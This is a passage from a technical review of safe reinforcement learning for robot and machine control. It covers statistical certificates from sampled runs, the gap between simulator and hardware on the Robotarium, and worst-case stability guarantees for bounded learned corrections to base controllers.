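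Another of Kresse and colleagues' controllers, for a simulated car, behaved safely in all 1,000 sampled runs but failed formal verification. ReachECO made it certifiable by changing its behaviour in 39 small regions of the state space. Kresse and colleagues note that the sampled runs may have missed rare failures or the verification may have been too cautious. Both explanations are compatible with the sampling theorem, because 1,000 clean runs only bound the violation probability to at most 0.3% with 95% confidence.

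ReachECO needs a model of the system and a controller that divides the state space into cells and assigns one action to each. Users of a black-box base controller usually have neither. They can still make a local repair by setting the agent's correction to zero in the region where runs failed, which leaves the base controller to act alone there. The region must begin early enough before the failure for the base controller to recover, and the repaired combination needs a new check.

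### Searching for failures

Engineers must find an agent's failures before they can repair it, and random sampling finds them inefficiently. *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (2026) reports that nearly all random scenarios are either so easy that every controller succeeds or so hard that every controller fails. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) report that low reward is a poor guide to a well-trained agent's failures, because its reward is high almost everywhere. Their method prioritises likely failures while keeping the test cases diverse, and it cut testing effort by more than half compared with random testing.

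Targeted scenarios can also improve training. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) trained agents in simulation to walk with a four-legged robot (Ant) and to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole). They then estimated two safe regions, a strict one and a more generous one. The safety of the states between the two is uncertain. In a second phase of training, they started runs from situations that tend to lead to these states, and compared this method with other ways of continuing the training. The table gives the lower and upper bounds on the violation probability, calculated from 1,000 runs.

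| Training | Ant | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 0.11 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.48 |
| Ordinary PPO continued | 0.20 to 0.45 | 0.21 to 0.43 |
| Random perturbations | 0.12 to 0.51 | 0.12 to 0.51 |
| Adversarial curriculum | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Targeted scenarios | 0.09 to 0.18 | 0.10 to 0.15 |

Random perturbations widened the interval on both tasks and raised its upper bound. Targeted scenarios lowered the upper bound by more than half. An adversarial curriculum, which deliberately makes training harder for the agent, came close to that reduction on CartPole. Agents trained with targeted scenarios also earned more reward than those trained with random perturbations (0.94 versus 0.74 on Ant and 0.96 versus 0.62 on CartPole, on a scale from 0 to 1).

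The paper reports averages over several seeds but not how much the results varied. Its perturbations were also normally distributed noise in the simulated dynamics during training, whereas Krasowski and colleagues add uniform noise to the inputs during a check. The comparison is therefore only indirect evidence about the two-stage procedure, but it suggests that engineers should retrain a failed agent on the situations that caused trouble instead of adding more random noise.

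The final check still needs new runs from the ordinary test distribution. Scenarios an engineer has chosen for their difficulty can show that a failure is possible, but the share that fail does not indicate how often the machine will fail in use.

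## The robot evasion experiment and the step from simulator to hardware

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications*, Krasowski, Akella, Ames and Althoff tried the whole procedure on a single task. A small wheeled robot has 300 steps, or ten seconds, to drive to a goal while a moving obstacle could cross its path. They ran the checks and training in simulation, then gave a demonstration on the Robotarium at Georgia Tech, whose robots outside researchers can program remotely.

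### The evasion rule

The specification requires a particular manoeuvre. A simple prediction extends the movements of the robot and the obstacle for one second, at their current headings and speeds. If the predicted distance falls to 0.4 metres or less within that second, and the obstacle is in front of the robot, the robot must evade. It has to turn in a prescribed direction, at up to 1.5 rad/s, until it is at a right angle to the straight line from its start to the goal. It may then drive straight on, away from that line. The obstacle's position and heading determine whether the robot must turn left or right. As an STL formula, the rule is

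φ = G( (obstacle in front and predicted distance ≤ 0.4 m) implies prescribed evasion )

Ships and cars follow rules of this kind. A ship must avoid collisions in a way that other ships can predict, and a car may have to overtake in a particular lane. Krasowski and colleagues point out that control barrier functions, a common tool for keeping a system out of unsafe states, cannot easily enforce a specific manoeuvre.

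The formula does not limit the distance between the robot and the obstacle. A robot can obey the evasion rule and still collide with the obstacle, either after turning the right way or because the obstacle hits it from behind. The certificate therefore covers only whether the robot follows the rule, which should usually prevent collisions but does not exclude them.

### Training and results

E limited corrections to the waypoint-following base controller to ±0.002 m/s and ±0.01 rad/s, which are tiny for this robot. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) gives the input limits of the Robotarium's robots as 0.2 m/s and π rad/s, so the agent could change the speed by up to 1% of its maximum and the turning rate by up to about 0.3%.

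Krasowski and colleagues first tried eight settings of PPO with three random seeds each, and training converged with all eight. They then trained agents from five seeds, for a million steps each, which would take about nine hours of driving in real time. Overtaking the base controller took 50,000 steps, which would take about 28 minutes.

The table shows robustness values from the checks and from a larger set of 200 simulated runs, along with four example runs on the real robot.

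| Controller | Lowest of 50 simulated runs | Mean of 200 simulated runs | Standard deviation | Example hardware runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base controller | 0.276 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.089 and 1.21 |
| Base controller with random disturbances | 0.276 | – | – | – |
| Learned agent | 0.221 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.114 and 1.62 |

### What the robustness values measure

A robustness value normally shows how close a run came to violating the specification. Krasowski and colleagues defined theirs differently. A run that breaks the rule scores −1, and any other run scores

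ρ = max( 1 − d_end / d_start, 0 ) + ( 1 − K/300 )

where d_start and d_end are the distances to the goal at the start and end of the run, and K is the number of steps it took. The first term is the share of the distance that the robot covered, and the second is the share of the time it had left. (The published formula also sums this score over all K steps, but the reported values fit the score without the sum.) The learned agent's best example run, at 1.62, reached the goal in a little under four seconds. Its worst simulated run, at 0.221, covered about 22% of the distance before time ran out.

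This definition is valid for the theorem, since ρ is at least zero exactly when a run obeys the rule. But ρ doesn't measure the margin of safety, so a robot that barely obeys the rule can score as high as one that never comes near the obstacle. All 50 runs in the final check obeyed the rule, which bounds the violation probability at 5% with 92.3% confidence. That bound would have been the same if the lowest score had been 0.001 or 1.5. The actual lowest score, 0.221, adds a performance guarantee that, with the same confidence, at least 95% of new runs will score that much or more.

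A conventional safety margin would probably have been close to zero. The rule's tolerance for driving straight, 0.01 rad/s, equals the largest turning correction in E. This agent mostly chose corrections near the edge of E, so if the base controller outputs a turning rate of zero while driving straight, the corrections can use up almost the whole tolerance.

The improvement in performance is also uncertain. If the 200 runs of each controller were independent, the standard error of the difference between the two means is

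√( 0.35²/200 + 0.32²/200 ) ≈ 0.03

The observed gain of 0.02 is smaller than that. Two equally good controllers would show a gain at least this large more than a quarter of the time. Each controller would need about 2,250 runs for a true difference of 0.02 to equal two standard errors.

The comparison would be more sensitive if both controllers started from the same states, because differences between the starts would then cancel. The starts may have been the same, since the table gives the base controller's lowest score as 0.276 both with and without disturbances, which would otherwise be quite a coincidence. If so, the learned agent did worse than the base controller from at least one of the 50 starts, by 0.055 or more. The training rewards are better evidence of an improvement than the test scores, because they compare the two controllers from the same state at every step.

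A gain of 0.02 is about what one would expect from such a small E. The largest speed correction gains 2 centimetres in ten seconds, which adds 0.02 to the score if the goal was a metre away. An engineer might get much the same result without any learning, by making the robot drive 0.002 m/s faster when heading towards the goal and 0.002 m/s slower when heading away from it. The experiment cannot rule this out, because its only baseline was the unmodified base controller. Krasowski and colleagues left out other methods that combine reinforcement learning with temporal logic, saying that those methods address a different problem.

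The learned agent still had room to improve. A run that reaches the goal scores roughly 1 or more, and by Cantelli's inequality, the agent's mean and standard deviation imply that at least about 30% of its runs scored below 1. Krasowski and colleagues explain that low scores mainly come from runs in which the robot has to evade and then has no time to return to its path. Corrections that amount to 2 centimetres do little to improve those runs.

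### The demonstration on the real robot

The certificate is based entirely on simulated runs. On the hardware, the worse of each controller's two example runs scored below all 50 of its simulated runs. This does not contradict the certificate, which allows up to 5% of runs to score below the simulated minimum. Krasowski and colleagues presumably chose the examples to show one bad run and one good one for each controller. They do not report the number of hardware runs, so the examples cannot show how often low scores occur.

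The positive scores mean that all four runs obeyed the rule, but on a real robot this may depend on how one measures the turning rate. A command can easily stay within 0.01 rad/s, about half a degree per second, but the wheels may not follow it that precisely.

The demonstration showed that the learned controller is fast enough to control the robot in real time, even in unoptimised Python, because each step requires only one pass through a small neural network and the base controller's calculation. The controller doesn't have to predict during operation whether the next action is safe.

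For this robot, an engineer could also have run the final check on the hardware. Fifty ten-second runs take just over eight minutes, plus the time to drive to each new starting position. The certificate would then apply to the real robot without any argument about the simulator. Hardware testing is much less attractive for a machine that a single failed run could destroy, or for a very small ε.

Even a certificate from hardware runs is valid only if the distribution of the system's behaviour does not change over time, as Krasowski and colleagues state explicitly. A fixed simulator meets this condition, but a real robot's batteries age and its wheels wear, so the test needs repeating from time to time. A new 59-run test will almost certainly contain a failure if the violation probability has risen to 10%, but the chance is only 70% if it has risen to 2%.

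### The same test in simulation and on hardware

Akella and Ames (2022), in *A Barrier-Based Scenario Approach to Verify Safety-Critical Systems*, applied the same test to the Robotarium's simulator and to its real robots. Three robots drove towards random targets for 100 steps, about three seconds. A *barrier function* h gave the smallest distance between any two of them, minus a required minimum, so a negative h was a violation. From the sampled steps, Akella and Ames calculated the largest number γ for which

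h(next step) ≥ γ · |h(current step)|

held every time. If γ is zero or more, every sampled run that started safe also stayed safe.

In the simulator, 100 runs gave γ = 0.953, so the margin never shrank by more than 4.7% in one step. On the hardware, 100 runs gave γ = −3.057, because in one run two robots came closer than the minimum distance. γ does not measure how serious this was, since a 1 millimetre margin that becomes a 3 millimetre shortfall gives roughly the same γ as a 10 centimetre margin that becomes a 30 centimetre shortfall.

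Akella and Ames then did 400 more runs on the hardware and found no step with a lower γ. Those runs may still contain violations, because a fall from 5 centimetres above the minimum to 5 centimetres below it gives a γ of only −1.

The stated bound of 0.14% on the violation probability, at 99.9999% confidence, is too optimistic. The calculation is valid only if the 10,000 sampled steps are independent, but they come from only 100 runs, and consecutive steps in a run are closely related. If each run counts as one sample, 100 runs without a violation support a bound of 3% at 95% confidence, or 13% at 99.9999%. A further 50,000 simulated runs, with an estimated violation probability close to zero, are better evidence of safety in the simulator.

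One violation in 100 hardware runs is compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 4.7%. If the hardware failed as rarely as once in 10,000 runs, a batch of 100 would contain a failure only 1% of the time, so the difference between simulator and hardware is probably real. It appeared even though the Robotarium already filters the robots' commands to prevent collisions. In another part of the experiment, a four-legged robot kept its distance from four fixed obstacles in all 50 runs.

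### Measuring and allowing for the gap

In principle, a certificate from the simulator can be extended to the hardware. If the probability of any event is at most δ higher in a hardware run than in a simulated one, a violation probability of at most ε in the simulator becomes at most ε + δ on the robot. However, small differences add up over a run. If these probabilities can differ by 0.01% at each step, δ can reach 3% after 300 steps. Nobody knows δ for a real robot, so researchers measure more concrete differences.

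One way to measure the gap between simulator and hardware is to compare the scores of whole runs. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) does this, and also uses the simulator to find a lower limit on how well a walking robot meets its specification. If 95% of simulated runs score at least ρ_min, and 95% of hardware runs score no more than 0.1 below the simulated run from the same start, then at least 90% of hardware runs score ρ_min − 0.1 or more.

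This would not work well for the evasion experiment. If the real robot breaks the rule when the simulated one does not, the score drops by at least 1, which is more than the lowest simulated scores could drop without failing. Establishing the 95% figure for the gap would also take 59 hardware runs, enough to certify the controller directly.

Comparing single steps yields far more data per run, and the result does not depend on a particular controller. Akella and colleagues drove a Robotarium robot to random places, gave it random commands, and compared its state one step later with a simple model's prediction. The largest of 600 discrepancies was 0.198, in a measure that combines metres and radians. The same theorem as before implies, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.5% of steps have a larger discrepancy. A total of 2,400 measurements agreed with this bound.

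They then added a random disturbance of up to 0.198 to every step of the model and looked for a controller that could handle it. After trying at least ten, they found one with a violation probability of at most 1%, at 95% confidence for a single test. On the real Robotarium, it reached its goal without a collision in all 40 runs, among ten fixed and three moving obstacles. A controller developed the same way for a four-legged robot succeeded in all 10 runs. These results alone show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probabilities are at most 7% for the first controller and 26% for the second, so the hardware tests support the method but do not confirm the 1% bound.

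The measured gap of 0.198 is also very large compared with E, whose largest correction changes the robot's state by about 0.0003 per step, nearly 600 times less. A Robotarium robot at full speed moves less than 7 millimetres per step, so most of the gap is probably an error in heading. Ordinary driving may well cause smaller errors than random commands do. Still, if a base controller tolerates random disturbances from this E, that is almost no evidence that it tolerates the real robot's errors.

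A bound for single steps also does not guarantee the same bound for whole runs. If each of 200 steps had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding the measured gap, 63% of runs would contain at least one such step. The disturbances in the model are random and largely cancel, but a robot with one weak wheel always makes errors in the same direction, so they can accumulate just as a learned agent's corrections can.

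In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap depend on the robot's state and input, so that a controller need not allow for the worst error everywhere. They compared a simple model of a TurtleBot, another small wheeled robot, with a detailed simulator that includes random variation. The detailed simulator stood in for the real robot, and they have not yet tested the method on hardware. From one starting state, a controller from their earlier method, which ignored the random variation, collided in 44 of 1,000 runs, while the new controller collided in none of 1,000.

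The formal guarantee, of about 96%, covers only the average trajectory, so individual runs can collide even if their average passes the obstacle safely. In the TurtleBot example, the bound on the gap was also almost constant. For one position coordinate, it was 0.112 metres and changed by less than a millimetre across all states and inputs. The bound seems very loose, since 0.112 metres is more than eleven times as far as the robot can drive in one step.

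### Experience with learned policies

Other learned policies have mostly transferred well to the Robotarium. In *JaxRobotarium*, Jain, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained groups of robots in simulation on eight tasks, such as navigation and warehouse deliveries, with four learning algorithms. In more than 200 hardware runs, many combinations of task and algorithm performed about as well as in simulation. Some performed noticeably differently, but adding random noise to the actions removed most of the difference. *Physics-Informed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Multi-Robot Problems* (2024) reports a 100% success rate for a navigation policy on the real robots, despite imperfect communication between them.

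These results are encouraging for performance but weak evidence of safety. Jain and colleagues ran each combination five times in their main hardware comparison. Five runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of up to 45%.

Safety mechanisms on the hardware can cause a gap between simulation and hardware. In *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026), the real robots had a protection layer that the simulation did not model, and this affected their behaviour more than any other difference. In some tasks it prevented collisions that were an acceptable part of the behaviour in simulation. The Robotarium's collision filter could have a similar effect. If it is active during operation, the checks should include it, because it changes the inputs that the robot receives and therefore the closed loop.

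### Later uses of the procedure

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the three-step procedure to another system or tested it independently. Krasowski reprinted the paper in her dissertation, and her later work with Dietrich and others improves the sampling guarantees but does not train a residual. *LTL-Constrained Policy Optimization with Cycle Experience Replay* (2024) cites the paper. No one has yet tried the procedure on motorway driving, which Krasowski and colleagues suggested as a harder test.

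*Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* has a similar aim but switches between policies. The switching is meant to maintain a chosen probability of meeting the specification throughout training, when the three-step procedure offers no guarantee.

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) is closer to the procedure's first check. Randomised smoothing adds noise to a system's inputs or actions, measures how often the system still succeeds, and uses that rate to derive a guarantee against small deliberate shifts. The paper tests this on three learned controllers in a simulated navigation task, using 256 random seeds fixed beforehand. A run succeeds if it incurs no safety cost before reaching its first goal or completing 500 steps. The shift is only about 0.0009 per step and always points against the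 controller's own action. An earlier attempt, which also required the robot to reach the goal, could not certify a success probability of even 50%.

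## Worst-case guarantees for a bounded residual

The procedure of Krasowski and colleagues has to test the trained agent separately because its first check covers only random corrections. A *worst-case guarantee* covers every sequence of corrections in E, so it holds for any agent whose corrections stay in E, including one that is still learning. Neither sampled-run check covers an agent during learning. Proving a worst-case guarantee usually requires a model of the system.

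### From bounded corrections to bounded deviations

Take again the robot whose base controller removes a tenth of its sideways deviation x from the planned line at every step. With the agent's correction e and a disturbance w from wheel slip, all in metres, the deviation follows

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + e(t) + w(t), with |e(t)| ≤ e_max and |w(t)| ≤ w_max

The standard tool for such proofs is a *Lyapunov function*, V. It gives each state a number that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, much like the energy of a pendulum, which friction reduces until the pendulum hangs still. In this example V(x) = |x| is enough, and the equation gives

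V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −0.1·|x(t)| + e_max + w_max

The controller removes 0.1·|x|, while the agent and the slip together add at most e_max + w_max. V therefore falls whenever |x| is above 10·(e_max + w_max). Applying the inequality step after step gives

|x(t)| ≤ 0.9^t · |x(0)| + 10·(e_max + w_max)

Control engineers call a system with this kind of bound *input-to-state stable*, or ISS. The effect of the starting position fades, and the size of the largest corrections and disturbances limits the remaining deviation.

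The engineer chooses E by working backwards from the safety requirement. Suppose the robot must stay within 0.5 metres of the line, and slip moves it by up to 0.02 metres per step. At the edge of this band, the controller pulls the robot back by 0.05 metres per step, which leaves 0.03 metres for the agent's correction. If the robot starts inside the band, no agent limited to 0.03-metre corrections can take it out, however long it runs.

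### Absolute and relative limits

*Adaptive control of a mechatronic system using constrained residual reinforcement learning* (Staessens, Lefebvre and Crevecoeur, 2021) is an early example of limiting learned corrections so that the original controller's robustness keeps the machine safe. Engineers tune industrial motion controllers to be robust in many conditions, which makes the controllers suboptimal in any particular one. In constrained residual reinforcement learning, an agent adapts the controller's output to the current conditions within a set limit.

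The limit can be absolute or relative to the base controller's output u. If π is the agent's output, between −1 and 1, the machine receives one of these inputs:

absolute: u + β_A·π

relative: u·(1 + β_R·π)

The absolute bound limits the correction to a fixed interval, like E in the earlier sections. The relative bound with β_R = 0.2 keeps the final command between 80% and 120% of the base controller's command.

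In the example, a relative limit of 20% means that the robot removes between 8% and 12% of its deviation at every step. Without slip, the deviation therefore shrinks to zero whatever the agent does, whereas an agent with an absolute limit can hold the robot at a deviation of 10·e_max. Relative corrections can still destabilise a controller that is already close to instability. If the base controller subtracts 1.8 times the deviation, for example, the robot lands on the other side of the line at 0.8 times the distance. An agent that increases the amount subtracted by more than about 11% makes each overshoot larger than the last.

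Staessens and colleagues used Lyapunov theory to prove stability for a broad class of mechatronic systems, which combine mechanics and electronic control. They also tested the method on a slider-crank, which converts between rotation and back-and-forth motion, as in a piston engine. According to a follow-up from Ghent University, *Optimizing Cascaded Control of Mechatronic Systems through Constrained Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), relative limits improved final performance more than absolute limits did for the same loss of performance during training.

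The follow-up also points out that a relative limit prevents the agent from acting when the base controller's output is zero. This matters when a disturbance persists. If slip pushes the robot 2 centimetres to the left at every step, the robot settles 20 centimetres from the line under the base controller alone. A 20% relative correction reduces this only to about 17 centimetres, while an absolute correction of 2 centimetres could cancel the slip.

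In the evasion experiment, by contrast, a relative limit would have helped with the rule about driving straight, because the turning correction would have been zero whenever the base controller did not command a turn. An absolute limit can also let the agent's correction outweigh the base controller's output. Fakouri and Keymasi-Khalaji note that their fixed torque limits do not rule this out, so they measure the ratio of the two.

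The follow-up applied relative limits to a simulated vehicle drivetrain with two motors and several nested controllers. With β_R = 0.2, the agent reduced the average speed error by 14.7% over 20 training runs, and performance dropped only slightly during training. A larger β_R increased both the final improvement and the temporary drop. The experiment supports the method's usefulness more than any worst-case guarantee, because the paper's stability analysis covers linear systems and the paper describes the resulting design principles as still far from practical.

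Stability also does not guarantee that other safety requirements are met. Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra (2023), in *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, limit the correction to each control channel and attribute closed-loop stability to these limits. They enforce the safe flight region separately, by constraining the probability of leaving it. In a detailed simulation, their agent reduced the docking error by 24%, to 0.25 metres. However, its output is a weighted mixture in which the base controller's share can fall to 10%. An ISS argument for adding a small correction does not cover weakening the base controller at the same time, so the mixture needs a separate proof.

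### Building the guarantee into the learned controller

Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems*, guarantee stability without a fixed limit on the correction. They start from a system that is already stable, either on its own or because a base controller stabilizes it. Their learned controller uses a model to predict the next state, subtracts the prediction from the state it then measures, and passes only the difference to a neural network, which chooses the correction.

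If the model is exact, the difference is the outside disturbance w, which the corrections cannot affect. The network's input therefore does not depend on its earlier corrections, so they cannot build up through feedback. If the network turns disturbances that die out into corrections that die out, the whole system is stable. Training such a network can therefore use any cost function and stop at any time without losing stability. Furieri and colleagues also prove the converse, that every controller that preserves stability has an equivalent in this form.

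If the model is inexact, the difference also depends on the state. Suppose the model of the robot assumes that 85% of the deviation remains after each step, when 90% does. The difference is then w + 0.05·x, and the loop is guaranteed to remain stable if the network amplifies its input by less than a factor of 0.1/0.05 = 2. If the model error is 0.01 instead, the limit rises to 10. Furieri and colleagues prove the general version, in which the restriction disappears as the model error approaches zero.

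This kind of stability does not guarantee that a robot avoids obstacles. The framework of Furieri and colleagues puts collision avoidance in the cost function, where it again trades off against performance.

Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, add limits on the system's inputs and outputs. Their base controller stabilises the system, and a learned "boosting" input, restricted to a chosen box, improves performance. They calculate a region that the system's state cannot leave, for any disturbance up to a given size and any boosting input in the box. Inside this region, the input and output limits also hold. They tested the scheme on a simulated process that neutralises the acidity of a liquid.

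A larger box generally allows better performance but can shrink the certified region, as the robot example shows. Suppose the motors can move the robot sideways by at most 0.08 metres per step. To certify a band of half-width D, the base controller and the agent together must stay within this limit, so 0.1·D + e_max ≤ 0.08. At the edge of the band, the controller must also overcome the agent and the slip, so 0.1·D ≥ e_max + 0.02.

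| Largest correction e_max (m) | Half-widths D that the engineer can certify (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| 0.03 | 0.5 only |
| 0.04 | none |

Ravasio and colleagues begin with the largest box that the input limits permit and shrink it if the certified region is too small. Krasowski and colleagues instead start small and enlarge E until a test fails. Ravasio and colleagues can start with a large box because they solve equations for a model instead of running the machine. Their model is a recurrent neural network with known parameters, and the guarantee holds for the real process only if the model's errors stay within the disturbances they allow for.

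### How conservative the bound can be

A proof may hold only for corrections so small that learning them is pointless. *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* reports this problem for a six-joint robot arm. The base controller plans ahead with a model and cancels the disturbances it can estimate, and the agent learns to cancel the rest.

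The Lyapunov function V is the cost that the base controller expects over the next few steps. If |x| measures the error in the joints' angles and speeds, and d is the disturbance that remains, the paper assumes that

V(next) − V(now) ≤ −c·|x|² + γ·|d|

The constant c describes how strongly the controller reduces errors, and γ how much a disturbance can increase V. In the worst case, the agent's torque adds to the disturbance instead of cancelling it. To ensure that V still does not rise when the error is above a chosen radius r, the paper limits the agent's torque to

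(c/γ)·(|x|² − r²)

and allows no torque when the error is below r. A disturbance of up to c·r²/γ can act at the same time without invalidating the guarantee.

The estimated constants are c = 9.65 and γ = 2.02, with r = 0.05. At an error of 0.1, the agent may therefore apply only about 0.04 newton metres of torque, while the disturbances it should cancel are on the scale of whole newton metres. The paper acknowledges that this limit would never let the learned compensation act, so it multiplies the limit by 3.5 and caps the result at 3 newton metres.

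By the paper's own formula, the radius of the guarantee then grows from 0.05 to

√( 0.05² + 2.02·3/9.65 ) ≈ 0.79

The formula includes the cap but not the multiplier. With any multiplier above 1, the agent can add more to V than the controller removes until the cap takes effect. This radius also assumes that the remaining disturbance is at most 0.012 newton metres. For a disturbance of 1 newton metre, the same inequality gives a radius of 0.46 without the agent and 0.92 with an agent that pushes the wrong way at full strength.

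The proof also depends on estimated constants. The paper takes c from the 10th percentile of simulated steps and γ from the 90th, so some steps in the simulation violate the assumed values. It assumes that a suitable operating region exists, because calculating one is intractable for this arm. The guarantee therefore holds only under these assumptions, although the paper describes it as holding for arbitrary policy outputs.

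The agent reduced the average tracking error on the real arm from 25.7 to 18.5 millimetres on a circle and from 27.8 to 23.1 millimetres on a figure of eight, with ten trials per path. In another test, an adversarial policy pushed as hard as allowed in the direction of the disturbance. The error stayed within the theoretical bound when the limit was active and grew much larger without it. The limit also made training more stable. Without it, the reward collapsed at one point and took tens of iterations to recover, and the final policy was worse.

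### Regulating the correction's authority

An engineer can regulate a correction's direction and timing as well as its size. In *Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts*, Jayasinghe, Gontero and colleagues (2026) keep a trained walking policy fixed and learn corrections while the robot operates, after a sudden change in its load, motors or contact with the ground. They limit the corrections for each joint and overall. They also weaken any correction whose sign is opposite to the base policy's action, and increase the agent's influence only while performance is poor.

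The table shows how long a simulated four-legged robot took to regain half the performance it lost when friction suddenly rose to 2.1 times its normal value. Each row adds a rule to those above it. The fixed policy alone did not recover within the 4,500 steps available.

| Rules on the correction | Average steps to recover |
|---|---|
| None | did not recover |
| Limit on size | 3,834 |
| Weaken opposing corrections | 448 |
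| More influence when performance is poor | 409 |
| More influence for joints with persistent errors | 189 |

Giving the learner four times as many internal features did not fix the unlimited version and slowed the full version to 339 steps. It helped the version with only a size limit, which then took 777 steps. In this experiment, controlling the correction usually mattered more than making the learner more expressive. On a real robot arm with altered motor strength, the average recovery time fell from 498 to 401 steps over ten trials. The hardware result is much weaker evidence because, if the trials were independent, the difference is about one standard error.

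*Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026), an earlier design by the same group, suppresses all opposing corrections. Keeping some of them makes sense because a base policy may overreact after the change. Agreement in sign does not guarantee stability either, since the overreacting controller described above becomes unstable when the agent adds more than 11% to the controller's output. Jayasinghe and colleagues prove that their rule never increases opposition to the base policy's action, but they assume rather than prove input-to-state stability for the complete system. In their simulations, both the fixed policy and the corrected one failed when the change was severe enough.

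### Projecting each update: SCPO

An engineer can also limit what the agent learns instead of fixing a set of corrections beforehand. Cao, Borrelli and Joa (*Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, 2025) start from a certified base controller with a Lyapunov function V and a region Ω that the system never leaves under that controller. They freeze the controller and add a neural network's output to its output. The network's last layers start at zero, so the combined controller initially behaves exactly like the certified one. The base controller always acts alone close to the target.

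The combined controller must meet three conditions for every state in Ω. The control input it applies must stay within the machine's limits, the next state must lie in Ω, and V must fall by at least a fraction 1 − γ of the decrease certified for the base controller. Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the stability margin that learning may use up. If these conditions hold, the system stays in Ω and is stable around the target.

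For the robot without slip, take V(x) = x². The base controller reduces x to 0.9·x, so V falls by 0.19·x². With γ = 0.5, V must still fall by at least 0.095·x², so the next deviation can be at most about 95% of the current one. At a deviation of 0.5 metres, the agent may push the robot outwards by only 2.6 centimetres but inwards by up to 93 centimetres, if the motors allow it. A fixed symmetric E would have to exclude most of these helpful corrections.

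The method, called SCPO, turns the conditions into safety values g, which must be zero or less. It then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current controller on a set of safety-critical test scenarios and calculate g.
2. Take an ordinary gradient step towards better performance, and calculate g for the resulting network weights.
3. Use this and other recent weight changes to estimate how g varies with the weights.
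4. Among combinations of these changes, find the one closest to the gradient step for which a cautious upper estimate of g is still zero or less.
5. Shorten the change if necessary, so that performance improves.
6. Run the scenarios with the new weights. If they all pass, accept the update. Otherwise, make the estimate more cautious and return to step 4.

The fourth step is the *projection*. Its upper estimate has the form

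g + (slope)·Δ + (ℓ/2)·Δ²

where Δ is the change in the weights and ℓ, the smoothness constant, limits how quickly the slope can change. Suppose a network has one weight, g is −0.3, the slope is 1 and ℓ is 2. A gradient step of 0.5 would raise the estimate to 0.45, so the projection shortens the step to 0.24, where the estimate reaches zero. The size of the projection problem depends on the number of stored changes and safety conditions, and not on the number of weights.

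Since the first controller is safe and the method accepts only safe updates, Cao and colleagues conclude by induction that every later controller is safe too. This conclusion depends on the value of ℓ and on the theorem's conditions holding everywhere in Ω, and the method only approximates both. It estimates ℓ from the differences between sampled updates, and the true value may be larger. The sixth step catches the resulting errors if they show up in the test scenarios, but a finite set of scenarios cannot establish that the conditions hold throughout Ω. Cao and colleagues describe the set as a tractable substitute for exhaustive verification and leave its best design to future work.

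The algorithm also has to run controllers that may be unsafe, because it evaluates each gradient step before projecting it. The search should therefore be run in a simulator, even if the accepted controllers are all safe. The scenarios used in training cannot serve as a sampled-run check of the final controller, because training selected weights that pass them.

In their control experiment, Cao and colleagues used a simulated mass that a limited force pushes along a line. The agent had to imitate a deliberately harmful expert, whose aggressive and noisy actions failed to stabilise the mass from many starting states. The learned controller moved towards the expert's behaviour but still reached the target from the states where the base controller did. This shows that the projection can reject harmful updates, but because the expert was worse than the base controller, it does not show how much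 faster or more efficient a machine could become. Cao and colleagues say the main limitation is that the method is conservative, since the projection only trims proposed changes and does not look for better directions.

### Proofs compared with sampled runs

Vignola, Lee and colleagues state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that no policy can be certified as safe for unknown dynamics without structural assumptions. Their method assumes that the real system differs from a nominal model by no more than a known limit, and that at least one policy is safe for every system within that limit. The sampled-run check needs neither assumption, but its guarantee covers only runs of the tested length, while an ISS bound covers runs of any length.

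Worst-case proofs usually certify a smaller set of corrections than tests with random corrections do. In the robot example without slip, corrections of up to 0.05 metres cannot take the robot out of its 0.5-metre band. With random corrections of up to 0.1 metres, the robot would leave the band in fewer than 1% of 300-step runs, so a 59-run check would pass more often than not. A learned agent could still take the robot out of the band with corrections of that size. The smaller set is the right one if nothing else will check the agent.

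Sampling runs has a clear advantage for complicated specifications because it requires only a robustness value for each run. Most of the proofs above show that a system is stable or stays in a region. Such proofs can guarantee that a robot avoids a fixed wall, but not that it turns right when an obstacle approaches. Ait Si and colleagues do prove worst-case guarantees for temporal logic, but their exact calculation requires a linear model.

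Some parts of a temporal rule are easy to prove. In the evasion experiment, the largest turning correction equals the tolerance for driving straight, so no correction in E can push the commanded turning rate past that tolerance when the base controller commands no turn. This proof needs no model of the robot, but the rest of the rule depends on how the robot and the obstacle move.

An engineer can combine a worst-case guarantee with a probabilistic one. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) uses a controller like that of Furieri and colleagues, which is stable for every setting of its learned parameters. It then adds a probabilistic guarantee for disturbances outside the training data. For the evasion robot, a worst-case proof could ensure that no correction drives it out of the arena, during training or afterwards, while the final sampled-run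 check covers the turning rule.

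## Runtime safety filters as another way to separate safety from performance

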